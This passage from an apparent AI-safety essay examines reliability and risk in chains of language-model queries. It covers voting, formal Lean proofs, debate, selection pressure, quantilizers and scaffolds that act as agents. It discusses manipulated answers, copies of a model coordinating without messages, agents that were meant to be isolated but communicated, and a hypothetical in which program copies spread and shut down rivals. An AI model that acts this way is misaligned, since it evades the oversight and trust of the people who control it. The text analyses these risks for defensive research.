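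Mittal also found that average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered from an error, so some of this decline may come from early mistakes carried forward rather than from new ones. The geometric curve was still the best of three candidate curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power, which treats long tasks as four times as long, predicts 33% for long tasks, and the model completed 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 84.8% of long tasks against a prediction of 74.5%. Four is also too low a factor if length is measured by human time, since the long tasks took people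 at least 30 minutes and the short ones five minutes or less. A larger factor would make the predicted success rates even lower. However, human time was a poor guide to the number of steps, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions.

The controlled experiment by Sinha and colleagues is therefore much better evidence that errors breed errors than either study of agents.

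### Repairing errors by repetition

If a model's mistakes are random, a group can remove most of them by asking the same question several times. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, calls this *reliability amplification*: combining several runs of a model that sometimes fails into a system that fails less often. The simplest version asks three times and takes the majority. Even if wrong answers always agree with each other, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are, which has a probability of

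3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If errors are independent, running each step three times and taking the majority answer reduces a 1% error rate per step to about 0.03%. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repetition.

Iterated amplification needs a way to correct errors because each round can multiply them. Suppose that the person again consults two copies of the model, that the training is perfect, and that the person makes no mistakes but cannot recognize a wrong subanswer. An error rate of 1% grows to about 2% after one round and 4% after two, and failure is almost certain after ten. If the person asks each subquestion three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate instead falls to about 0.06% after one round and about two in a million after two. In this example, repetition lowers the error rate as long as the initial rate is below roughly one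 in six.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried repetition on a much longer chain. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning. Each move went as follows:

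1. The scaffold gives the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The scaffold discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The scaffold collects more replies in the same way, each from a fresh query, until one answer has three more votes than any other.
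5. The scaffold passes the winning move and position to the next query, and nothing else.

Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a two-vote lead reduces the error rate per step to about one in 10,000, and each additional vote of lead divides it by 99. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

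| Steps | Lead needed for a 90% chance of success | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | about 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | about 4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5 | about 5 |

The system solved the puzzle without error. The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 per step, so a chain without voting would have made about a thousand mistakes.

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one. The task also suited voting because every step had one short right answer, so correct replies matched exactly. Voting on larger pieces quickly requires many more queries. If each query covered 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, only about one reply in 23,000 would be fully correct. Two good versions of a report section would never match word for word, so a group can use this kind of vote for a number,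 a yes-or-no judgment or the next line of a calculation, but not for a whole section.

Meyerson and colleagues used multiplication as a first step towards less structured tasks. They used some queries to generate ways to break up a problem and others to vote on them. With enough votes, the system always multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers.

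### When every copy makes the same mistake

More votes help only if the right answer is the most likely one. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Suppose a predictor assigns a 60% chance to an author writing "10 cents" and a 40% chance to "5 cents". A single query then gives the right answer 40% of the time. Repeating the query until one answer leads by three votes reduces this to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2%. This happens even though the predictor correctly predicts what people would write. A group using a predictor therefore has to choose conditions that make a competent author likely before it can benefit from voting.

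Errors shared by every copy also limit an otherwise very reliable chain. If all copies give the same wrong answer on 0.1% of steps, the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly cannot exceed 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, however many votes the group collects. The correlated mistakes in *MortarBench* suggest shared errors are common.

Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. In a preliminary test, two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps never went wrong on the same step. But in the full run, when the researchers counted very long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Discarding these replies removed many of the shared errors. One step still needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong replies for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the largest disk on a peg for the top one.

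Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes so that no single phrasing causes the same mistake every time. Using several models could also help if they have different weaknesses. The gains from voting vary. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B as many tokens for parallel attempts as it would have used for written reasoning. A majority vote over those attempts improved the running totals only slightly, while written reasoning helped much more.

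### Isolation and recovery

Separate contexts stop mistakes from spreading. When Sinha and colleagues gave a model only its most recent turns, it kept the running total correct for longer because its context contained fewer old errors. Long contexts also cause other errors. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had seven models work through long lists in a single output, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. As the list and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens combined, average accuracy fell by 62.8%. After losing their place, the models often continued to sort items correctly, but the items were no longer the ones in the input. The researchers recommend numbering the items, saving results in stages and splitting the work into smaller units.

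However, isolation can remove information that a step needs. In Mittal's experiments, as tasks grew longer, agents that saw a shortened history and a record of the current state did worse than agents that saw the full history. This result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because of what the shortened history left out. The latest running total contains everything the next addition needs from earlier steps, and a full list of disk positions is enough to choose the next move in the Towers of Hanoi. Mittal thinks his agents did worse because they could no longer draw on their earlier reasoning. Research is closer to Mittal's case, since a bare result rarely contains everything a later section could use.

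Complete isolation also prevents recovery. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show this in *LEAD* with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers must swap places along a single row. With n checkers of each color, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 13 of each need only 195. As in the million-step experiment, each query contained the strategy and the current position.

OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each color it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but left out one checker from a long run of identical ones when writing out the new position. On those steps, voting selected the wrong position. The next query included the board with the missing checker but no record of the earlier board, so the model could not detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*.

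Their method, also called LEAD, gives the model a little more context when a step looks difficult:

1. The scaffold asks for the next step several times and accepts the answer if every reply agrees.
2. If the replies differ, the scaffold asks for sequences of eight steps, some starting from the current position and some from the position before it.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made.
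4. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the next step, and the scaffold stops when one answer leads by three.

The longer sequences help because a model may get a step right partway through a sequence that it would get wrong at the start. With 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when the sequence began at that step, 74% when it began one step earlier, and 100% when it began two steps earlier. Compared with ordinary voting, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from 76% to 100% with 11 checkers of each color, and from 16% to 56% with 12.

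LEAD used more than four times as many tokens as ordinary voting in the 12-checker test. It also cannot correct a step after the scaffold has accepted it. If every reply in the first round is wrong in the same way, the scaffold accepts the error without further checking. With 17 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 gave such uniformly wrong replies so often that the researchers increased the first round from 17 replies to 70, to make it more likely that at least one would disagree. Some mistakes also appear only when someone compares distant parts of a chain.

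Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps differed largely from model to model, which supports mixing models in a vote. Mixing models may be a better first remedy than adding context, because including more of the earlier work in a query makes the query's condition less probable.

### Voting on answers that might be manipulated

Taking the most common answer, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, can greatly reduce the chance of using a manipulated one. Suppose the six parts of the example report had answers short enough to vote on, and each query independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of returning a manipulator's work. If the group asks for each part three times, a manipulator has to supply at least two of the three answers to win a vote. The chance of this happening for any part of the report is about two in a billion, compared with 6 in 100,000 if the group asks for each part only once.

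But the group now makes 18 queries instead of six, which triples its chance of receiving at least one manipulated answer, to about 18 in 100,000. Their condition for using a vote, that the discarded answers do no harm, therefore matters more as the number of votes grows.

When the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, a script can count the votes without anyone reading the surrounding text, although this does not protect the computers that run the model. Voting on computer programs is much riskier. Two correct programs rarely match line for line, so the natural way to compare them is to run them all and see which output is most common, but this means running the manipulator's program before the votes are counted.

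## Checking an answer assembled from many parts

A vote among copies of a model shows only that they agree. To find out whether an assembled answer is correct, someone has to check its parts and how they fit together. This works best in mathematics, because a program can check both exactly.

### Two proofs checked by computer

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. It suits divided work because a proof can use a lemma (an intermediate result) without using the lemma's own proof. Suppose a theorem follows from lemmas A and B. One agent can prove the theorem assuming A and B, while a second proves A and a third proves B. They need to agree only on the exact statements of A and B. If Lean accepts all three proofs, the theorem is true, unless the proofs are circular. For example, one agent could prove A by assuming B while another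 proves B by assuming A, and Lean would accept each proof on its own.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude models worked this way to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Early attempts failed, according to Anthropic, because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by members of DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, and their collaborators. Prove2Me keeps all the statements in one structure, linked by their proofs, so agents can see which ones still need work.

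Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that used 29,511 theorems. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. These reviews sometimes failed. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued one case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. Had the error gone unnoticed, the agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. In a chain without an exact checker, later answers could have relied on the false lemma.

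Prove2Me checked each proof separately, so the team still had to check the whole. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the final theorem depended on an unproved statement or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the final theorem matched a reference statement. Another program, written independently of Lean's checker, also accepted the proof.

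In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second proof, by a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and worked without Prove2Me. No researcher steered them, although the program running the experiment sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

The company Axiom Math took on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the plan the agents received, which had 108 milestones. The agents' system divided the work into about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (Huxiu, 2026).

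| Project | Time | Agents | Lean code | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first proof | 11 days | Dozens | 13 million lines | A one-line statement of the theorem and occasional priorities |
| Fermat, second proof | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | About a seventh as much | 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch and 47 lemmas from the first proof |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | 43.1 million lines | An initial plan and direction from engineers and mathematicians |

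All of these were trained agents, not pure predictors, and they shared plans and results as they worked. A predictor given that much earlier work would have to condition on all of it. The agents also had human proofs to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote that the AI version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. For a predictor, a request for a detailed proof of a lemma from a 1977 paper is a fairly ordinary condition, while a request for a proof of an open conjecture may not be.

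Axiom's project did require some new mathematics. Axiom found many minor errors in the published proof and 34 places where it had to depart from the proof significantly. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 argument for the theorem was false, and that Axiom worked with two experts in the field to repair the gap with a new theorem. The error had been in the published record for 40 years when exact checking exposed it.

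The first Fermat proof also shows a drawback of working in isolation. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication makes the proof harder to maintain but doesn't affect its correctness.

### What an exact check leaves out

Lean checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the theorem means what they intended. This is quick for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement involves only whole numbers and powers. The agents used restricted versions of several famous results in the proof, but that can't weaken a final statement that people have read. The classification is harder to check because its statement involves 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, all of which must be defined correctly.

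If a group chooses a statement and Lean correctly accepts a proof of it, the statement is true even if a manipulator wrote the proof. The group can then believe the answer whatever the odds r/x are. Hubinger and colleagues still doubt that checkable proofs solve the safety problem, because few useful outputs can be verified formally and reading a manipulated output might itself do harm.

The six-part report illustrates the first difficulty. One section might prove that a training method works under certain mathematical assumptions. Lean could check the proof, but not whether a real AI system meets those assumptions, whether an experiment is worth running, or whether the finished report would be safe to use.

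Reading is easier to avoid, because a script can send a proof to Lean and report only whether it passed. Nobody needed to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof to know that it was valid. A group that wants to learn from a proof still has to read at least part of it.

The computer that checks the proof can also be attacked. A release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug, fixed that July, that could let a malicious program make the checker accept a false theorem. To look for signs of cheating in the Fermat proof, Buzzard had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the resulting list of about 100 lines himself and concluded that a hidden trick was extremely unlikely. A group that suspects its proofs might come from a hostile superintelligence would want several independent checkers, running on isolated computers.

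### Obfuscated arguments

For most research questions, the final judge is a person. In *debate*, a proposed way to help that person, two AI models argue about an answer and the judge decides which is right. The debaters focus on narrower and narrower claims so that the judge has less to check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one step in that function, then to the first model's description of a library that the step uses. The judge may then only have to look up which version of the library is installed.

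This works if an honest reviewer can find the faulty step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests with human debaters and judges in which this often failed, because a dishonest debater could make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The person making the argument may not know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification.

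A number too large to factor provides a simple example. Suppose N has 1,000 digits and is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that N isn't prime without finding either factor. Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that N is prime and gives this argument:

1. N has no prime factor in the first range of numbers.
2. N has no prime factor in the second range.
3. The same is true of every other range, up to the thousandth.
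4. Together, the ranges cover every number up to the square root of N, so N is prime.

The debater has chosen the ranges so that, as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Each of the first 1,000 claims therefore has a 99.9% chance of being true. But exactly one of them is false, so the argument is certainly wrong. Both debaters know this from the fast test, but neither can tell which claim is false.

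An honest opponent who picks a range at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. Repeatedly dividing the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ranges doesn't help. After about 170 rounds, the debate would reach a single number that the judge could test as a factor by division, but the opponent would have to choose correctly in every round, which amounts to guessing a factor with hundreds of digits.

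The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument. If N were prime, all 1,000 claims would be true, but they would look no more plausible than they do when N is composite. A dishonest opponent could then insist that one was false without saying which. In this example the judge can run the fast test instead, but a research question may have no such test.

A chain of queries could produce an obfuscated argument without a hostile author. Suppose a predictor answers hundreds of small questions, the scaffold discards every answer that a reviewer finds implausible, and the group assembles the rest. This leaves only the errors that reviewers can't see. The group may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, for instance because a similar chain reached the opposite one, but not know which answer to replace.

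### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the error. It has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob:

1. Alice answers a question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
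4. They repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.
5. The result determines the reward each model receives in training.

Suppose Alice argues that N is prime, and Bob gives each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. At those probabilities, one claim is false on average, which is enough to undermine the argument. To win, Alice would have to show that 99.9% is too low for a particular range, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Alice therefore has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, whereas older versions of debate required Bob to find the false claim.

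Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice. Once Alice's strategy is fixed, Bob can play her against herself many times to find estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth. An honest Bob then wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if nobody can locate her error.

The method's weakness is that Bob can use the same defense against a correct argument. Alice would lose with her 1,000 ranges even if N were prime, because she couldn't show that 99.9% was too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice can win to cases where she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

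If an argument needs all of 100 independent claims to be true, a small drop in their probability can greatly weaken it. As with the 100-step chains earlier, lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% leaves the conclusion only 37% likely. If the argument needs only 60 of the 100 claims, lowering the probability of each from 90% to 89% makes almost no difference, because at least 60 will still almost certainly be true. A program supported by many overlapping tests is more like the second case.

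A long mathematical proof is more like the first. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had an independent 0.01% chance of being false, the chance that all of them were true would be about 5%. The proof is convincing because Lean leaves almost no doubt about any single step. When only people can judge an argument, Alice would need to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and for some questions there may not be one. The protocol then rejects a true answer, so the group loses useful work but does not end up trusting a false answer.

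The evidence for the method is still mainly theoretical. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have given some positive results, but the ones the paper cites predate this protocol and don't show whether training would produce an estimator as good as the theory requires.

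Debate is also of limited use with predictors because it trains models to win, and a predictor trained this way may stop being a predictor. Its guarantee is also an average over many questions. That is enough to provide a mostly accurate training signal, but a group that one manipulated answer could ruin needs a stronger guarantee.

### Ought's test with movie reviews

Both methods assume that someone can judge a single step reliably. Ought tested this assumption with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Ought's staff wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid.

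Participants identified implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought considered the method brittle even though the arguments had only one to five steps. It expected better results from clearer guidelines, larger trees and kinds of evidence beyond direct quotations.

This kind of disagreement quickly becomes a problem as arguments get longer. If judges wrongly reject one valid step in ten, they will reject 41% of valid five-step arguments. The experiment applies directly to any chain whose parts go to human reviewers, though it doesn't show how predictors write. A current language model might judge such steps more consistently than Ought's participants did, but consistent judges can share the same mistakes.

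### Predicting whether local checks will work

Before sending any queries, a group can learn a lot about whether its checks will work by trying to write down what each part must provide, in enough detail that later parts need nothing else. A lemma meets this standard, but the earlier question about one street light did not, because it left out the city's efficient lamps. A reviewer who saw only that question would have approved the wrong figure. When the requirements are hard to write down, mistakes are likely to be in how the parts fit together, and someone will have to read several parts together to find them.

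Next, the group can test its reviewers on a similar problem that people have already solved. It can insert errors into some of the parts, give the parts to reviewers separately, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct parts they reject. Wrong rejections matter as well as missed errors because they add up across parts. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct parts, they will object to something in 11% of correct six-part reports. In a correct 600-part report, they will almost always object to something, and the group will have to decide which objections to ignore.

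This test probably overstates how well the reviewers find errors, because whoever inserts an error knows where it is, and the worst errors in a real chain are ones nobody can find. The group should also ask how much its conclusion would change if every part were slightly less certain. If the conclusion needs every part to be right, small doubts accumulate just as errors do, and they matter far more across 600 tiny answers than across six sections. An argument made of many small parts is often less stable, even though each part is easier to check.

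Some sections of a report may be easier to check than others. Lean can check a section that proves a theorem, and tests can check much of a section that supplies a program, if the group can run it safely. A section that predicts how a new AI system will behave after training may be impossible to check well until someone builds the system. If the other sections depend on that prediction, checking them won't make the report reliable.

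## Judging the risk of the whole chain

A chain can do harm even if every condition in it is mild and every answer passes its checks. The group may choose among answers in a way that favors a hidden flaw, or let a program act on the answers in pursuit of a goal. Some parts that are harmless alone also become damaging when combined.

### Keeping the best answer at every step

Suppose a group asks for ten versions of each section of its six-part report and keeps the best of each. That takes only 60 queries, but the versions can be combined into a million possible reports. If the sections don't affect one another's quality, the group ends up with the same report it would have chosen as the best after reading all million.

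Selection this strong can make rare outcomes much more common. If a single query returns a particular answer with probability q, that answer appears among N versions with probability at most Nq, and the group can keep it only if it appears. Choosing the best of ten therefore makes any given answer at most ten times as likely, and doing so at six steps makes any given combination of answers at most a million times as likely. An outcome that occurs in one unselected chain in 100 million could occur in as many as one selected chain in 100.

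The last column of the table counts the doublings in each increase, which researchers call bits.

| Selection | Largest possible increase in a rare outcome | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10, once | 10 times | 3.3 |
| Best of 2 at each of 6 steps | 64 times | 6 |
| Best of 10 at each of 6 steps | 1,000,000 times | 20 |
| Best of 2 at each of 100 steps | about 10³⁰ times | 100 |

Suppose the report describes a system for monitoring AI agents. About 4.6% of the answers for each section leave out a safety check on the assumption that another section includes it. If the group always takes the first answer, all six sections omit the check in about one report in 100 million. But designs without the check are cheaper to run. If the group asks for ten versions of each section and keeps the cheapest design, each section omits the check 38% of the time, and all six omit it in about one report in 340.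 This is below the limit of one in 100 because more than one of the ten versions sometimes omits the check. The omission can happen without a hostile author, and a reviewer who saw only one section would have little reason to object.

Selection has a much smaller effect on harms that need only one bad answer. Generating ten versions of every section makes a manipulated answer only about ten times as likely. The factor of a million applies to harms that need all six sections to go wrong in the same way.

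Conditioning is also a form of selection. A condition of probability x can make any other event at most 1/x times as likely, so six separate one-in-ten conditions can together make an event up to a million times as likely. Using separate queries makes a hostile author unlikely, but the finished report can still be very unusual. Any flaw that tends to accompany what the group asked for will also be more likely in the report. If the group also keeps the best of ten versions at each step, the two factors multiply and the limit rises to a trillion.

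### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit this kind of selection while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to achieve a goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. If c(a) is the cost of action a, and costs are never negative, then

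expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ 10 × expected cost of the base distribution.

The designers don't need to know what the costs are. Suppose a person who invests a company's savings accidentally does $1,000 of damage to other people in an average year. A 0.1-quantilizer based on that person does at most $10,000 of damage on average, even if its goal mentions only profit. A system that maximizes profit has no such limit and might crash the market if that were profitable enough. Taylor also showed that no strategy with this kind of limit on cost performs better than a quantilizer.

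However, the limit weakens when a quantilizer acts repeatedly. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a chain with selection at every step has the same difficulty. Six 0.1-quantilizers in a row allow a factor of a million. To keep the total factor to ten over six steps, each step would have to pick from the top 68% of answers, which would hardly improve them. A group could instead assemble complete reports without selecting any sections, then pick one at random from the best tenth, but this would give up much of the quality gained by selecting each section.

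The limit is also relative to the base distribution. If the predictor assigns a catastrophic action a probability of one in a million, a limit that permits a millionfold increase allows the action to become certain.

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a different limit, called a KL penalty. It discourages the new model from departing too far from a trusted one, usually the pre-trained predictor. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the number of bits by which each output has become more likely. Because it is an average, it can be small even when a rare output has become much more likely. For example, a model could raise the probability of an act from 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 100 with a KL divergence of less than one bit, whereas a quantilizer with a one-bit limit could at most double that probability.

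Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify another weakness when the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person. The predictor is based only on the person's past behavior, so in an unfamiliar situation it has to give some probability to acts the person would never choose. An agent whose goal favors one of those acts may be able to take it without departing far from the predictor. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit is therefore unreliable for controlling an advanced agent. Language models in 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but the researchers trained one by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice.

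"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", and argues that this avoids the problem in theory. A quantilizer based on a predictor shares part of the weakness, because its guarantee is relative to what the predictor guesses a person would do rather than what the person would actually do. A group that selects heavily among a predictor's answers therefore needs to know how the predictor treats acts that no trustworthy author would consider, and the predictor's performance on ordinary questions is little evidence of that.

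### The scaffold as an agent

The scaffold for the six-part report could be a fixed list of six requests. It could also be a program that does the following:

1. It asks the predictor what actions are available.
2. It asks what would probably happen after each one.
3. It takes the action with the best predicted result.
4. It adds what happened to the next query and starts again.

Although the predictor still only makes predictions, the program repeatedly chooses actions for their effects, so together they form an agent. Its goal is the criterion the third step uses to rank results.

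Suppose the group wants a review committee to accept its report, and the program ranks actions by the chance of acceptance. The program might query the model about which reviewer is most likely to object, what evidence she finds convincing, and which week she will be too busy to read the appendix. People ask such questions all the time, so the conditions are mild and r/x is tiny for each query. The program could still use the answers to get a bad report past her. If it ranked actions by the report's accuracy instead, queries about her schedule would not help, but it would need a way to measure accuracy.

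*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by Veedrac, takes this idea much further. It describes a very capable text predictor that has no desires, keeps no memory between queries, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs all the code.

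The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or sent thousands of emails and placed a dozen orders. Or one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were poorly coordinated and written code to fix this. Later copies might then have rewritten the original program, spread to other computers, stored their results in a database and shut down less organized versions of themselves. Together they would have formed a powerful agent, although the model itself would not have changed.

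Veedrac thinks the danger comes from the quality of the answers. A program that acts towards a goal is an effective way to get paperclips, so a model that gives good enough answers will eventually suggest such a program. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the next best answer may be to call another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a factory, the advice may include a technology that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

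A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay objects that Veedrac began with an intuition and presented it as an argument. The commenter thinks the essay implies that being an agent and being good at achieving outcomes are unrelated, and that this is false on any reasonable definition of the terms. The objection has some force against the story's ending, where each step in the program's growth is possible but the essay doesn't estimate the probability of any of them. It matters less for the opening, because a program can clearly choose actions by their results even when the model it consults does not.

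The opening has also become ordinary, since trained models now write and run programs that call other models. In Martin's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, a lead agent directed 999 helpers. The chance that the program would crash is less reassuring than it was when Veedrac wrote, because agents can now often finish tasks that take people a day. A pure predictor would also have learned from its training data that such programs exist and work.

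Quantilizers offer only partial protection here. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. In 2015, it would have been bizarre for a person with an office task to write a program that repeatedly consults an AI. By 2026 this was common, so a predictor of human behavior would not give it a low probability.

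Nate Soares of MIRI has asked why a chain of human-like reasoning should still be safe once it is powerful enough to achieve something people can't. Being able to read the steps doesn't guarantee safety, because a million harmless thoughts can add up to a dangerous plan, as they do when a team of people designs a weapon. If a scaffold also selects the thoughts that work best, the result may resemble human thinking at every step and still be something that very few people would have produced.

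### Answers that work together

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has pointed out that dividing a task safely requires pieces that are harmless on their own and cannot work together to cause harm. Suppose one query produces software that accepts remote instructions for maintenance, and another produces software with access to a laboratory's equipment. Each program may be reasonable alone, but together they could let an outsider run the equipment.

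Answers can fit together in this way by accident, and selection makes such accidents more likely. They can also fit together because a model intends them to. Separate contexts prevent one query from sending a message to another, but copies of a model can sometimes coordinate without messages. Suppose a harmful plan needs two copies to choose the same one of 1,000 possible flaws. Copies that choose at random match one time in 1,000, but copies that both choose the first flaw in alphabetical order always match. A deliberate plan like this requires either the model or a predicted author to have aims of its own, which is one reason it matters whether all the answers are likely to come from the same kind of predicted world.

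A developer who scored a predictor on how accurate its whole series of answers turned out to be would reward it for choosing early answers that make later ones easier to predict. Training only on fixed data doesn't directly reward this behavior.

Even the absence of messages needs checking. In August 2026, METR reported that agents supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated. Those were trained agents with tools, and a predictor that only returns text has fewer ways to communicate. But the scaffold can create a channel if it writes results to a shared file that later queries read.

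A group can make coordination harder by using different models for parts that could be dangerous together. Models from different developers are less likely to share habits, though they may have learned many of the same habits from the same internet pages. The group can also have someone restate an answer before passing it on, which removes hidden signals in the wording. Neither measure helps if the harm is in the content that the next part needs, so someone still has to look at the parts together.

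### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about whether composition preserves safety. Christiano's case for iterated amplification resembles a proof by mathematical induction. The first model imitates a trustworthy person. If one model is trustworthy, the person aided by copies of it should be too, and so should the next model. Christiano aims to keep the system safe at every stage, so that nobody has to make an already powerful system safe. The overseers are always almost as capable as the model they are training.

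In a 2018 critique, Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He thought an exact imitation of a person would be as safe as that person, unlike a model trained to win the person's approval. But he did not know how quickly that safety would disappear as the imitation became less exact. His broader complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but only in ways that seemed to make other problems worse. He could not see any single version of the plan that worked as a whole, and he considered the difficulties severe.

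In the discussion that followed, another participant guessed how Yudkowsky would respond to Christiano's point about small steps. Yudkowsky would agree that a safe system almost as clever as the next one would be very useful, but he would object that the learning method needed to train even the first safe model might already be powerful enough to produce a model with hidden aims. In that case, the induction would never start.

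Even if every imitation is exact, combining them can be dangerous, because a tree of workspaces can run harmful algorithms that the people carrying out the steps may not recognize. A clerk who multiplies two numbers, for example, can't tell whether they are for a bridge or a bomb. Good intentions in every workspace therefore protect the whole only if someone understands the work's purpose and would notice if it changed.

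The dispute matters more for amplification than for a single chain. A research group that uses a predictor for one report doesn't train a new model on the result, so it avoids losing a little safety with each round of imitation. If people choose the six sections and understand how they fit together, they also have the overview of the task that the clerks lack. They lose that overview if they let the model divide the task into hundreds of pieces by a method nobody understands.

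### Security amplification

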